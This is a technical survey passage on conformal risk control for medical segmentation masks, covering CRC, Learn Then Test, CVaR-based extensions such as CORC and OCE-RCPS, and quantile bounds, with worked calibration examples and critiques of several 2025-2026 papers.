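CRC and RCPS both require a loss that never rises as λ grows. The FNR meets this condition, but a hospital may also want to limit the false discovery rate, the share of marked pixels that are healthy. This share can go up or down as the mask grows.

Conformal risk control (CRC) can fail badly for non-monotone losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an artificial example in which the loss at each λ except the highest is 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, independently of the loss at every other λ. The loss at the highest λ is always 0, so only that value is safe. Suppose the probability is 0.2, there are 99 calibration cases, and the limit α is 0.10. Each unsafe λ then has a 0.27% chance of passing the CRC test by luck. With 1,000 unsafe values, the chance that at least one passes is 93%, and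 CRC takes the first that does. The expected loss is 0.186, nearly twice the limit.

One repair is to replace the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any larger λ. This new loss never rises with λ, so CRC works, but the masks may be needlessly large unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of λ as a series of hypothesis tests instead:

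1. List the candidate values of λ before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, test the hypothesis that its mean loss exceeds α. The p-value is an upper limit on the chance of a calibration mean as low as the observed one if the hypothesis were true. It can come from the same inequalities as the RCPS bounds.
3. Accept the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.

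With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted λ has a mean loss of at most α. The hospital can therefore choose any accepted value, even if it uses the same data to decide. If no candidate passes, the method gives no threshold.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, 800 patients and δ = 0.10, the simple Hoeffding margin rises from 0.038 to 0.066. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase. The hospital decides on an order in advance, with the most promising candidates first, tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. It can accept an unsafe value only if it wrongly accepts the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. For the FNR, testing from the highest λ downwards gives the same threshold as RCPS with the same bound.

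Learn Then Test can also choose several settings at once. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, uses CRC for the single threshold that controls hallucinated content. It has two settings for omissions, so it chooses them by fixed-sequence testing on a grid of combinations.

In two papers from 2026, researchers study how far the average loss can exceed α if a hospital uses a CRC-type rule on a non-monotone loss. Aldirawi and colleagues give a worst-case bound for independent cases, provided that the last candidate's mean loss is at most α. With 100 candidates, the expected loss exceeds α by at most 0.056 at n = 1,000 and 0.018 at n = 10,000. The worst-case excess is of order √(log(number of candidates)/n), and they prove that CRC cannot achieve a better rate without further assumptions.

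*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relates the excess to stability, meaning how much a patient's loss rises on average if the hospital chooses the threshold without that patient's data. For a monotone loss, CRC's excess is zero. For the false discovery rate on the polyp images, with 500 calibration cases, Angelopoulos estimated it at about 0.00007. The worst-case formula of Aldirawi and colleagues gives 0.080 for 500 cases and 100 candidates, so the excess appears to be far smaller for real segmentation losses than for the artificial example. However, the smaller figure comes from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves it to future work to prove that such estimates are reliable. A hospital that needs a proved limit for one particular calibration set still needs Learn Then Test, which was more conservative in the same experiment.

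### Limiting the share of badly served patients

The average loss reflects individual failures more closely when the loss is yes-or-no. For example, the loss can be 1 if a patient's FNR exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is then the share of patients for whom the mask misses more than half of the lesion. This loss never rises with λ, so CRC and RCPS apply unchanged. With 99 calibration patients and a limit of 10%, CRC accepts a λ if at most nine of them have an FNR above 0.5. For yes-or-no losses, CRC is identical to conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

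Limiting the share of patients whose FNR exceeds 0.5 to 10% is the same as keeping VaR at β = 0.9 at or below 0.5, with the probability taken over both the calibration set and the next patient. Like any limit on VaR, this one does not account for how far a patient's FNR exceeds 0.5. CVaR does, but it is not the average of a fixed loss. In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether CRC could be extended to it.

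## Controlling an optimized certainty equivalent on average

In 2025, Yeh and colleagues extended conformal risk control (CRC) from the average loss to CVaR and every other OCE with a nondecreasing φ. Their method, conformal OCE risk control (CORC), applies the same CRC procedure to a different loss.

### Running CRC on a penalized loss

The hospital first fixes a reserve t. It then replaces each patient's loss L(λ) with the penalized loss

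t + φ(L(λ) − t)

and runs CRC on the penalized losses. The imaginary patient that CRC adds still has the worst possible loss, 1, which becomes t + φ(1 − t). CORC takes the smallest λ that satisfies

[Σ (t + φ(Lᵢ(λ) − t)) + t + φ(1 − t)] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the sum runs over the n calibration patients. The proof that the OCE of the next patient's loss is then at most α takes three lines:

1. The OCE is the lowest value of t + E[φ(L − t)] over all reserves, so it is at most the expected penalized loss at the fixed t.
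2. Because φ is nondecreasing and t is fixed, the penalized losses never rise with λ, never exceed t + φ(1 − t), and are exchangeable if the original losses are.
3. CRC's guarantee therefore applies to them, and the next patient's expected penalized loss is at most α.

When φ(x) = x, the reserve cancels and CORC is the same as CRC. The argument fails at the second line for mean-variance, because its φ decreases in places.

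Suppose that a hospital has 800 calibration patients and wants CVaR at β = 0.9 to be at most 0.20. At some λ, 720 of the patients have an FNR of 0.05 and 80 have an FNR of 0.15, so the CVaR in the calibration set is 0.15. Whether this λ passes depends on the reserve:

| Reserve t | Average penalized loss, with the imaginary patient | Passes at α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.612 | no |
| 0.05 | 0.162 | yes |
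| 0.10 | 0.161 | yes |
| 0.15 | 0.161 | yes |
| 0.19 | 0.2001 | no |

With no reserve, every missed pixel counts tenfold, including the routine misses in the 720 easy patients. A reserve of 0.19 uses up nearly the whole limit, and the imaginary patient uses up the rest. The guarantee holds for any fixed t, so a poor choice of t makes the masks larger but keeps the threshold valid.

If no λ passes, the hospital uses the highest λ, so that setting has to be safe. For the FNR it is safe whenever t lies between 0 and α, because a mask that covers the whole image misses nothing and the penalized loss is at most t. Yeh and colleagues require only that the OCE at the safest setting be at most α, which is not enough in general. Suppose the OCE is the mean loss, α is 0.10 and there are nine calibration patients. At the safest setting, the model fails completely on 10% of patients. At the only other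 setting, it also fails completely on another 10%. CRC picks the riskier setting if none of the nine patients fails under it, which happens with probability 0.8^9, or 13%. The expected loss is then 0.13 × 0.20 + 0.87 × 0.10 = 0.113, above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that no patient's loss at the safest setting exceed α.

### Choosing the reserve on other data

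The hospital must not choose t on the calibration set. If it did, t would depend on the calibration patients but not on the next patient, so the n + 1 penalized losses would no longer be exchangeable. Fitting t to the calibration set would also make the estimated risk too low on average, as happens with small training batches.

The best reserve depends on λ, which the hospital does not yet know. Yeh and colleagues recommend running the procedure on a separate set of labelled cases, such as the training set, and keeping the t that gives the least cautious threshold. Using the training images requires no extra labels. But a network usually does better on images it has already seen, so the chosen reserve may be too low for new patients and the masks larger than necessary. Huang and colleagues instead choose the t with the lowest average penalized loss on their 200 separate polyp images. Setting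 these images aside leaves fewer for calibration.

### How many patients CORC needs

Even a perfect record is not enough if the calibration set is small. Suppose that the model misses nothing in any of the n patients. For CVaR with a reserve of at least 0, only the imaginary patient is then above the reserve, and the condition becomes

t + (1 − t) / ((1 − β)(n + 1)) ≤ α.

Solving for n gives

n + 1 ≥ (1 − t) / ((α − t)(1 − β)).

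The right-hand side is smallest at t = 0, where it equals 1/(α(1 − β)). A negative reserve would only raise the requirement. For α = 0.10 and β = 0.9, the hospital therefore needs at least 99 patients, compared with nine for the mean. The minimum rises to 189 at t = 0.05 and to 909 at t = 0.09. With the best reserve, the smallest possible calibration sets are:

| Limit α | Mean | CVaR, β = 0.9 | CVaR, β = 0.95 | CVaR, β = 0.99 |
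|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 49 | 99 | 499 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 99 | 199 | 999 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 199 | 399 | 1,999 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 999 | 1,999 | 9,999 |

For entropic risk, the same reasoning gives n + 1 ≥ (exp(γ) − 1) / (exp(γα) − 1). At α = 0.10, n must be at least 54 patients for γ = 3 and 3,667 for γ = 8.5.

Real models make errors, so a hospital needs more patients than this. The calibration patients' average penalized loss must be below α by a margin of at least (t + φ(1 − t) − α)/n. For CVaR at β = 0.9 with α = 0.20 and t = 0.05, this margin is 0.012 with 800 patients, compared with 0.001 for the mean. With 99 patients, the CVaR margin is 0.094, almost half of α.

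Yeh and colleagues leave open how close CORC comes to the limit α, but the lower bound for CRC partly answers this. Under the conditions of that bound, the expected penalized loss is at least α − 2(t + φ(1 − t))/(n + 1). In the example with 800 patients, it is at most 0.024 below α. Any further gap between the OCE and α arises because the reserve is not optimal for the final λ. Bai and Ramdas's improvement to CRC should also work on penalized losses, where the larger margin leaves more room for improvement, but their experiments with CRC cover only expected losses.

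### Pooling two sources of chance

If thousands of hospitals each drew their own calibration set, chose a λ and then examined one new patient, CORC would limit the OCE of the new patients' pooled losses. As with CRC, both the calibration set and the new patient are random.

This also limits the average of the hospitals' own OCEs. The pool is a mixture of the individual hospitals' loss distributions, and Blier-Wong and colleagues show that every OCE is concave in such mixtures. The average OCE over calibration sets is therefore at most the pooled OCE, which is at most α. Huang and colleagues state CORC's guarantee in this averaged form, but the pooled form is stronger. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to an FNR of 0.05 in every patient and the other half to 0.15. The CVaRs average 0.10, but the pooled CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.15. A limit of α = 0.10 on the average would allow this case,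 but CORC's pooled guarantee rules it out.

For CVaR, the pooled form also implies a high-confidence bound on the mean. If CVaR at β = 0.9 is at most α, no group making up at least 10% of the pooled patients can have a mean loss above α. Hospitals whose λ gives a mean FNR above α must therefore make up less than a tenth of all hospitals, since otherwise their patients would form such a group. So with independent patients, fewer than one calibration set in ten can lead to a mean FNR above α. Risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS) give the same guarantee for the mean at 90% confidence.

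CORC does not limit how often a hospital's own CVaR exceeds α. Since the CVaRs average at most α and none is negative, at most half of the calibration sets can give a CVaR of 2α or more, but this is a weak guarantee. In 1,000 trials on the polyp images with a limit of 0.20, Huang and colleagues found that CORC kept CVaR at β = 0.9 within the limit for 65% of calibration sets, and entropic risk at γ = 3 for 58%. Their own method, OCE-RCPS, sets a confidence level for each calibration set.

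### Losses that move in opposite directions

CRC requires that no patient's loss rise as the setting becomes safer. Yeh and colleagues prove that CORC does not need this condition for CVaR. Some patients' losses may rise and others fall, as long as each patient's loss moves in only one direction. The reserve must also be at least the largest possible loss at the safest setting, and at most α.

CRC works on the penalized losses, even though it would not work on the original ones, because CVaR ignores losses below the reserve t. A loss that rises towards the safest setting is highest there, and even there it is at most t, so its penalty is zero at every setting. Only losses that fall towards the safest setting can exceed t, and these still fall after they are penalized.

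The argument holds for any φ that is flat below zero. It fails for the mean and for entropic risk because changes below the reserve also affect both. It also does not cover the false discovery rate, which can both fall and rise within a single image. The stability analysis by Angelopoulos could in principle apply to penalized losses, but CVaR's φ can magnify an instability by a factor of up to 1/(1 − β).

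### Training the network and the threshold together

A network trained in the usual way may need very large masks to meet a strict limit. Yeh and colleagues therefore propose conformal risk training, which adjusts the network so that the threshold it will later receive does less damage. Each training step on the polyp images works as follows:

1. Split the batch of images at random into two halves.
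2. Use the first half as a small calibration set and compute λ from it.
3. Apply this λ to the second half and calculate a smooth version of the false positive rate, the share of healthy pixels inside the mask.
4. Change the network's weights θ to lower that rate, taking into account that θ also affects λ.

If ℓ is the smooth false positive rate, the gradient in the last step is

dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂λ) × (dλ/dθ).

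Ordinary training with a fixed threshold would use only the first term. The second term needs the derivative of a threshold found by search, which is simple for the FNR. The cutoff 1 − λ equals the score of one lesion pixel in the first half, the pixel that the mask cannot lose without breaking the limit. If training raises this pixel's score, the cutoff can rise, and healthy pixels drop out of the masks across the whole batch.

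A gradient that depends on one pixel is noisy, so Yeh and colleagues average it over the pixels with the closest scores. The number of pixels they use is 0.5% of the number of lesion pixels in the batch. Averaging steadies training but may bias the gradient, and they leave the analysis of that trade-off to future work. Their theory gives an exact gradient when the losses change in steps, as the FNR does, and when they are smooth and convex in the setting. It does not fully characterize when a gradient exists.

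After training, the hospital calibrates λ again on fresh cases. The final guarantee therefore holds however well or badly the training went.

The minimum sample size also applies within each batch. The first half must have at least 99 images for any useful λ to meet either a mean FNR limit of 0.01 or a CVaR limit of 0.10 at β = 0.9. Batches of two or four three-dimensional scans would therefore be far too small. Yeh and colleagues used batches of 400 polyp images and updated only the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into a mask. The search for λ added less than 50 milliseconds per batch.

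The idea has a precedent in radiotherapy. He, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance*, combined CRC with training to triage treatment plans, because checking plans by measurement is slow and can delay care.

### Smaller masks on the polyp images

Yeh and colleagues tested the training on 2,188 images from four of the five polyp collections. They used 1,450 for training and randomly split the other 738 ten times into 400 for calibration and 338 for testing. For each limit, they compared PraNet with no further training, PraNet trained further on cross-entropy, and PraNet given conformal risk training for that limit. CRC then set the threshold for each. The table gives the share of healthy pixels that the masks covered.

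| Limit on the mean FNR | No further training | Cross-entropy | Conformal risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 81.1% | 46.5% |
| 0.05 | 52.4% | 58.0% | 38.5% |
| 0.10 | 25.6% | 29.3% | 15.2% |

More training on cross-entropy made no clear difference, so the improvement comes from the new objective, not the extra training. Yeh and colleagues report an average reduction of 23–42%, and a highest false positive rate of 80% without their method. The averages in the table imply slightly larger reductions of 27–45% compared with no further training.

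At the strictest limit, the masks still contain almost half of the healthy pixels, so they are of little use to a doctor who wants to know where the polyp is. At a limit of 0.10, the improvement could matter more in practice.

At that limit, the mean test FNR after conformal risk training was 0.106, slightly above it. The excess may be due to chance, because the standard deviation across the ten splits was 0.021. The 400 calibration images also seem to have been used to choose the learning rate and the stopping point. If so, the network was partly fitted to them, and they were not strictly exchangeable with the test images.

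Conformal risk training also makes the network less suitable for other uses. The cross-entropy loss rose from 2.8 to between 5.8 and 11.9, so the network's scores became worse estimates of probability. The training targets one limit, so a hospital that changes its limit may have to retrain the network to get the full benefit.

This experiment controlled only the mean FNR. A mean of 0.05 is compatible with a CVaR of 0.50 at β = 0.9, so the results do not show whether the worst-served patients fared better or worse.

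### A tail limit for battery storage

Yeh and colleagues did control a tail measure in their electricity experiment. A battery operator predicts the next day's hourly prices, plans when to charge and discharge, and multiplies the plan by a factor between 0 and 1, which serves as the threshold. At 0 the battery stays idle and cannot lose money. A larger factor increases the loss on days when the plan loses money and increases the profit on other days, so the daily losses move in opposite directions and only the CVaR theorem applies.

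The data cover 2,189 days from 2011 to 2016. Yeh and colleagues limited the CVaR of the daily financial loss to 2, 5 or 10, in the units of the price data, at β = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. CVaR stayed within the limit for all three versions of the price model. Conformal risk training improved the task loss, which combines profit with penalties for wear and lost flexibility, by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with CORC on the original model. Training directly on the task loss while ignoring the threshold brought no improvement.

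The experiment makes the guarantee look firmer than it would be for a real operator. Losses have no natural maximum here. Yeh and colleagues assumed that a full-size plan never loses more than 100 because none did in their training and validation data, but a single worse day would violate that assumption. They also assigned days to calibration and testing at random, which makes the days exchangeable, whereas an operator calibrates on past days and trades on later ones.

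CORC was also fairly conservative. With the threshold set after ordinary training, the test CVaR was 19–35% below the limit. Larger calibration sets narrowed the gap, with diminishing returns, because they gave less weight to the assumed worst day.

Yeh and colleagues also changed the reserve by 10% and 50% and found little effect. In four of the nine combinations of limit and level, however, the chosen reserve was 0.0 after rounding, so a percentage change hardly moved it. Shifts by a fixed amount are more informative. At a limit of 2 and β = 0.9, raising the reserve by 1 reduced the operator's net benefit from 8.6 to 6.8, and raising it by 2 reduced the benefit to 0.7. At a limit of 10, raising the reserve by 2 reduced the benefit by only about 2%. The reserve can be somewhat wrong without much harm, unless it comes close to the limit. The minimum size of the calibration set also grows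 as the reserve nears the limit, because it depends on α − t.

### When cases are not exchangeable

CORC, like CRC, depends on exchangeable cases. If a hospital replaces its scanner or begins to see sicker patients, the old calibration set no longer guarantees the limit. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by adjusting the setting after every case. Applied to the FNR, its rule raises λ when a patient's penalized loss is above α and lowers it otherwise. A second rule updates the reserve from the losses seen so far.

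For losses from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the first T losses exceeds α by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the cases. A poor reserve again makes the method too cautious but not invalid. However, the constant is so large that at β = 0.9 the bound still allows an excess of about 0.3 after 10,000 cases, which makes it of little use to a hospital that wants a CVaR below 0.20. The method also needs the true outline of each lesion soon after the model marks it, and radiologists rarely draw these outlines in routine care. Chen and colleagues tested the method on investment portfolios and on toxic text from language models, where losses are easier to observe.

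## Certifying a tail-risk limit with high confidence

A hospital that calibrates once cannot count on conformal OCE risk control (CORC) to keep its own CVaR within the limit, because CORC's guarantee averages over calibration sets. The hospital needs the guarantee of risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS), with the OCE in place of the mean loss:

P(OCE(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over calibration sets. One way to obtain this is to bound the mean of the penalized loss that CORC uses. Another is to bound the whole loss distribution and calculate the tail risk from that.

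### RCPS on the penalized loss

Huang and colleagues take the first approach in OCE-RCPS. As with CORC, the hospital chooses a reserve t on separate labelled cases and replaces each loss L with t + φ(L − t). It then runs RCPS on these penalized losses, choosing the smallest λ for which the upper confidence bound on their mean is at or below α at that λ and every larger one.

The mean penalized loss at a fixed reserve is never below the OCE, so an upper confidence bound on that mean also bounds the OCE from above with the same confidence. Because the OCE never rises as λ increases, the rest of the proof is the same as for RCPS and also assumes that the calibration cases are independent.

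This argument requires only the OCE itself to fall as λ rises, so the reserve can differ from one λ to the next, provided that all the reserves are set using separate data. CORC's proof, however, requires every patient's penalized loss to fall as λ rises, and changing the reserve could prevent that.

For a loss that can rise with λ, such as the false discovery rate, the hospital can apply Learn Then Test to the mean penalized loss.

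### A reversed sign in the betting formula

Huang and colleagues use the betting bound. With penalized losses Zⱼ and bets ηⱼ, the form that Bates and colleagues prove valid gives a gambler who bets against a mean of R a wealth of

(1 − η₁(Z₁ − R)) × … × (1 − ηᵢ(Zᵢ − R))

after i patients. The formula in the OCE-RCPS paper has a plus sign in place of each minus, so the gambler profits when losses are high.

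Suppose all 800 calibration patients have a penalized loss of 0.30, every bet is 0.05 and δ = 0.20. With the minus sign, the upper bound on the mean is 0.340. With the plus sign, wealth at R = 0 grows by a factor of 1.015 per patient and ends near 150,000, above the required 1/δ = 5. The upper bound is therefore 0, although the mean is 0.30, and a worse model would pass even more easily. In the experiments, OCE-RCPS produced larger masks than CORC, which the formula with the plus sign would not do, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

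Bets also have to be small enough that no single patient can push the gambler's wealth below zero, or the proof fails. Bets of up to 1 are safe for losses between 0 and 1. But for CVaR at β = 0.9 with a reserve of 0.05, one patient's penalized loss can reach 9.55, so bets have to stay below about 0.105. Huang and colleagues require only that bets be positive. The simplest precaution is to rescale the penalized losses to run from 0 to 1, calculate the bound and scale it back.

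### Why the tail is costly

For CVaR at level β, the penalized loss runs from t to t + (1 − t)/(1 − β). At β = 0.9 and t = 0, it runs from 0 to 10, a range ten times as wide as that of the original loss. The margin in Hoeffding's simple bound grows in proportion:

(1 − t)/(1 − β) × √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 800 patients and δ = 0.20, the margin is 0.032 for the mean but 0.317 for CVaR with no reserve. Even if the model missed nothing in all 800 patients, the hospital could certify only that CVaR is at most 0.317, so it could not certify a limit of α = 0.20. A positive reserve t narrows the range but also adds t to the bound, and the total never falls below 0.317.

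Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so bringing it back to 0.032 would require 80,000 patients, 100 times the original 800. At β = 0.99, it would require 10,000 times the original number.

Most of this cost comes from the simple bound, not from the tail. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a population in which half of the penalized losses are 0 and half are 10. A model that is close to meeting a limit of 0.20 cannot have such losses, because its mean penalized loss is about 0.20. A bound that takes this into account has a margin of roughly

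√(2α log(1/δ) / ((1 − β)n)),

so at β = 0.9 it needs about ten times as many patients as a comparable bound on the mean. That is the same factor by which estimating CVaR is harder than estimating a mean.

Every method also needs a minimum number of calibration patients. Suppose a model fails completely on slightly more than a share α(1 − β) of patients, so that its CVaR is just above α. The chance that n calibration patients include no failure is about (1 − α(1 − β))ⁿ. A method that certifies any model with no failures among these patients must keep this chance at or below δ. The table gives the smallest calibration sets for CVaR at β = 0.9, assuming the model misses nothing in any patient.

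| Limit α | CORC | Any method, 80% confidence | Any method, 90% confidence | Any method, 95% confidence | Simple Hoeffding bound, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49 | 80 | 114 | 149 | 2,879 |
| 0.10 | 99 | 161 | 230 | 299 | 11,513 |

The sharper Hoeffding bound attains these minimums with a reserve of 0.

Real records are not flawless, and then the size of the tail losses matters. Take again the 800 patients of whom 720 have an FNR of 0.05 and 80 have an FNR of 0.15, so that CVaR in the calibration set is 0.15. With a reserve of 0.05 and 80% confidence, the upper bounds on CVaR are:

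| Method | Upper bound on CVaR |
|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding bound | 0.451 |
| Sharper Hoeffding bound | 0.224 |
| Betting bound, rescaled losses and a constant bet of 1 | 0.174 |

Only the betting bound certifies a limit of 0.20. It is tight here because the tail losses are moderate and similar. If eight of the 800 patients instead had an FNR of 1 and the other 792 had 0.05, CVaR in the calibration set would be slightly lower, at 0.145, but even the best constant bet would give a bound of 0.218. So a hospital needs the largest margin above the calibration CVaR when its model fails rarely but completely, which is the kind of failure that motivates a tail limit.

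Entropic risk widens the range of the losses by an amount that depends heavily on γ. With a reserve of 0.10, the widened range is about 4.7 at γ = 3 and almost 250 at γ = 8.5.

### Results on polyp images

Huang and colleagues compared OCE-RCPS with CORC in 1,000 trials on the polyp benchmark, with a limit of α = 0.20 and a target confidence of 80%. Mask size is the median ratio of the mask's area to the polyp's true area.

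| Risk measure | Method | Share of trials within the limit | Mask size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | CORC | 0.65 | 7.98 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | OCE-RCPS | 0.83 | 8.45 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 3 | CORC | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 3 | OCE-RCPS | 0.93 | 2.74 |

CORC does not guarantee an 80% satisfaction rate, so its two figures are consistent with its own guarantee. The added confidence enlarged the masks by only 6% for CVaR but by 57% for entropic risk. The satisfaction rate for entropic risk was 0.93 against a target of 0.80, which suggests that a tighter bound could avoid part of that increase.

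Another experiment used CVaR at β = 0.9 with a limit of 0.40 and raised the target confidence from 60% to 90%. OCE-RCPS met every target by enlarging the masks. CORC has no setting for confidence, and its rate stayed at about 0.6 throughout.

The true confidence of OCE-RCPS is probably higher than these rates. Each trial compares the limit with the CVaR of 781 test images, and only 78 of them make up the worst tenth, so the CVaR of an unlucky test set can exceed the limit even if λ is safe for the whole population. Under a rough normal approximation, a method that meets the limit for the population with exactly 80% probability would meet it on the test set in only about 72% of such trials.

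### Whether an eightfold mask is useful

With a CVaR limit of 0.20, the typical mask covers more than eight times the area of the polyp. A polyp that fills a tenth of the frame would get a mask that covers most of the image. The tail limit accounts for nearly all of this excess. When Bates and colleagues limited the mean missed share per polyp to 0.10 with 90% confidence on the same images, the average mask was about as large as the average polyp.

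If the mask is compact, an eightfold area could still show an endoscopist where to look again, since a circle with eight times the area is only 2.8 times as wide. However, lowering the cutoff adds the pixels with the next-highest scores, wherever they are, so part of the extra area may lie on healthy tissue in patches separate from the polyp. Huang and colleagues report only the size of the masks, not how scattered they are.

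The mask is useless for measuring the polyp. It would be harmful in planning radiation, where every extra pixel would mean irradiating more tissue. Even these large masks can leave out part of a lesion, because the limit still permits a mean FNR of 0.20 in a tenth of patients.

The entropic limit gives much smaller masks, but it is weaker. At γ = 3, Model A from the earlier examples has an entropic risk of 0.222 and a CVaR of 0.55, so it would nearly meet an entropic limit of 0.20 even though it marks only a tenth of the lesion in one patient in twenty.

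The underlying problem is probably the network. If PraNet gives some polyps low scores throughout, a single λ can include them only by lowering the cutoff on every image. A network that scores the difficult polyps higher would help far more than additional calibration data. More data would bring the bound closer to the true CVaR, but switching from CORC to OCE-RCPS enlarged the masks by only 6%, so there is little to gain.

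### Bounding every quantile at once

OCE-RCPS requires the hospital to choose a risk measure before calibrating. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement by bounding the entire loss distribution.

Let F(x) be the share of all patients whose loss is at most x, and let X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎ be the n calibration losses in increasing order. If the patients are independent and the loss distribution is continuous, the shares F(X₍₁₎), …, F(X₍ₙ₎) behave like n sorted random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the disease. Statisticians can therefore calculate in advance values b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every F(X₍ᵢ₎) is at least bᵢ. The guarantee also holds when losses can tie.

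These values define a pessimistic loss distribution that assigns the smallest calibration loss to a share b₁ of patients, the next smallest to a share b₂ − b₁, and so on. The remaining share, 1 − bₙ, gets the largest possible loss, 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every quantile of the true distribution is at or below the matching quantile of the pessimistic one. When this holds, the mean, VaR and CVaR of the pessimistic distribution are all upper bounds on the true values.

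Snell and colleagues state the result for weighted averages of quantiles, which include the mean, VaR and CVaR. They also consider the average of the quantiles between two levels, for users who cannot decide on a single level. Entropic risk is not a weighted average of quantiles with fixed weights, but the pessimistic distribution also bounds it, because raising every quantile cannot lower a monotone, law-invariant measure.

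The tightness of the bound depends on how the values bᵢ divide the permitted error. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method subtracts the same amount everywhere. With 800 patients and δ = 0.20, bᵢ is about i/800 − 0.032, so the bound assigns a loss of 1 to 3.2% of patients. These patients alone contribute 0.317 to CVaR at β = 0.9, the same figure as under the simple Hoeffding bound. The reason is similar too, since the method treats the tail as if it were as uncertain as the middle of the distribution.

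The highest shares vary very little. With 800 patients, F(X₍₈₀₀₎) exceeds 0.998 with 80% probability. The Berk–Jones method uses the exact distribution of each sorted value, so it subtracts far less from the highest shares. Snell and colleagues refine the method for CVaR by dropping the smaller calibration losses, which do not affect the tail, and using the whole error allowance on the rest.

They compared the bounds on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where the task was to list the objects in each picture. The loss combined missed objects with wrongly listed ones, and the confidence level was 95%.

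| Method | Guaranteed CVaR, β = 0.9 | CVaR on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones, tail only | 0.419 | 0.207 |

Even the best guarantee is twice the actual CVaR, partly because Snell and colleagues divide δ among all candidate thresholds. A hospital that limits the FNR can avoid this division because the RCPS rule works for any monotone measure.

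Berk–Jones's generality also makes its bound on the mean looser. It guaranteed a mean of at most 0.088, whereas the betting bound guaranteed 0.055, close to the actual 0.048. In return, the user can switch risk measures afterwards. If a hospital chooses its threshold by CVaR and a regulator later asks for VaR, the same calibration data give a valid answer. Choosing the threshold for the mean instead of CVaR made little difference in this test, raising the guaranteed CVaR only from 0.453 to 0.472.

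### A margin from the normal distribution

A bound that holds for every measure at once is too cautious for any one of them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore estimate the chosen measure directly and add a margin from the normal distribution. For CVaR, the bound is

CVaR of the calibration losses + z × s / ((1 − β)√n).

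Here z is the (1 − δ)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, and s is the standard deviation of the losses after every loss below VaR has been raised to VaR. The estimate is a weighted sum of sorted values, which statisticians call an L-statistic.

For the 800 patients with FNRs of 0.05 and 0.15, s is 0.03 and the bound at 80% confidence is 0.159. This is lower than the betting bound of 0.174, and even lower than 0.162, the average that CORC compares with the limit after adding its imaginary patient.

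The bound can be this low because it does not account for failures that are missing from the calibration set. If the model misses nothing in the calibration set, s is zero, so the margin and the bound are also zero, however few patients there are. Suppose a model fails completely on 1% of patients and misses nothing in the rest, so its CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.10. A calibration set of 200 patients has a 13% chance of containing no failure. A bound with a nominal confidence of 90% would therefore be too low for at least 13% of such calibration sets.

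Chen and colleagues' theorem establishes the confidence level only in the limit of infinitely many cases, although they describe their guarantees as valid for finite samples. The theorem also assumes a continuous loss distribution, which does not hold when some patients have an FNR of exactly 1.

Their experiments concern toxic text. A language model, Llama 2 7B, generated 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The researchers then set a cutoff on one automatic toxicity score to limit the CVaR of another, which stood in for human ratings. With 6,000 prompts for calibration, the normal margin kept CVaR within the limit and closer to it than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Berk–Jones bounds did, especially at β = 0.9. The normal approximation should work well with that many cases, but few hospitals have 6,000 outlined scans. The experiments were also repeated only 15 times, which is too few to verify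 95% confidence.

### Counting where future losses can fall

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) aim for a bound that is as tight as the normal one and also holds for small calibration sets. They fix the number of future patients, m, and ask where those patients' losses will fall among the n calibration losses.

The n sorted calibration losses divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 bins. Before anyone has seen a loss, every way of distributing the m future patients over these bins is equally likely. With two calibration patients and two future ones, there are three bins and six arrangements, each with probability 1/6. The two future patients share a bin in three of these arrangements and are in different bins in the other three.

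The method then works as follows:

1. For each arrangement, move every future patient to the upper edge of their bin. The upper edge of the top bin is 1.
2. Calculate the risk measure of the resulting m losses.
3. Take the (1 − δ)-quantile of these values over all arrangements as the upper bound.
4. Choose the smallest λ whose bound is at most α.

Suppose the two calibration losses are 0.10 and 0.40, and the measure is CVaR at β = 0.5, which for two patients is the larger loss. After the move to the upper edges, CVaR is 0.10 in one of the six arrangements, 0.40 in two and 1 in three. The bound is therefore 0.40 at 50% confidence and 1 at 90%. For realistic numbers of patients, there are too many arrangements to list, so Shi and colleagues sample them at random. With 10,000 draws, there is a 95% probability that all the estimated probabilities are within 0.014 of the exact ones.

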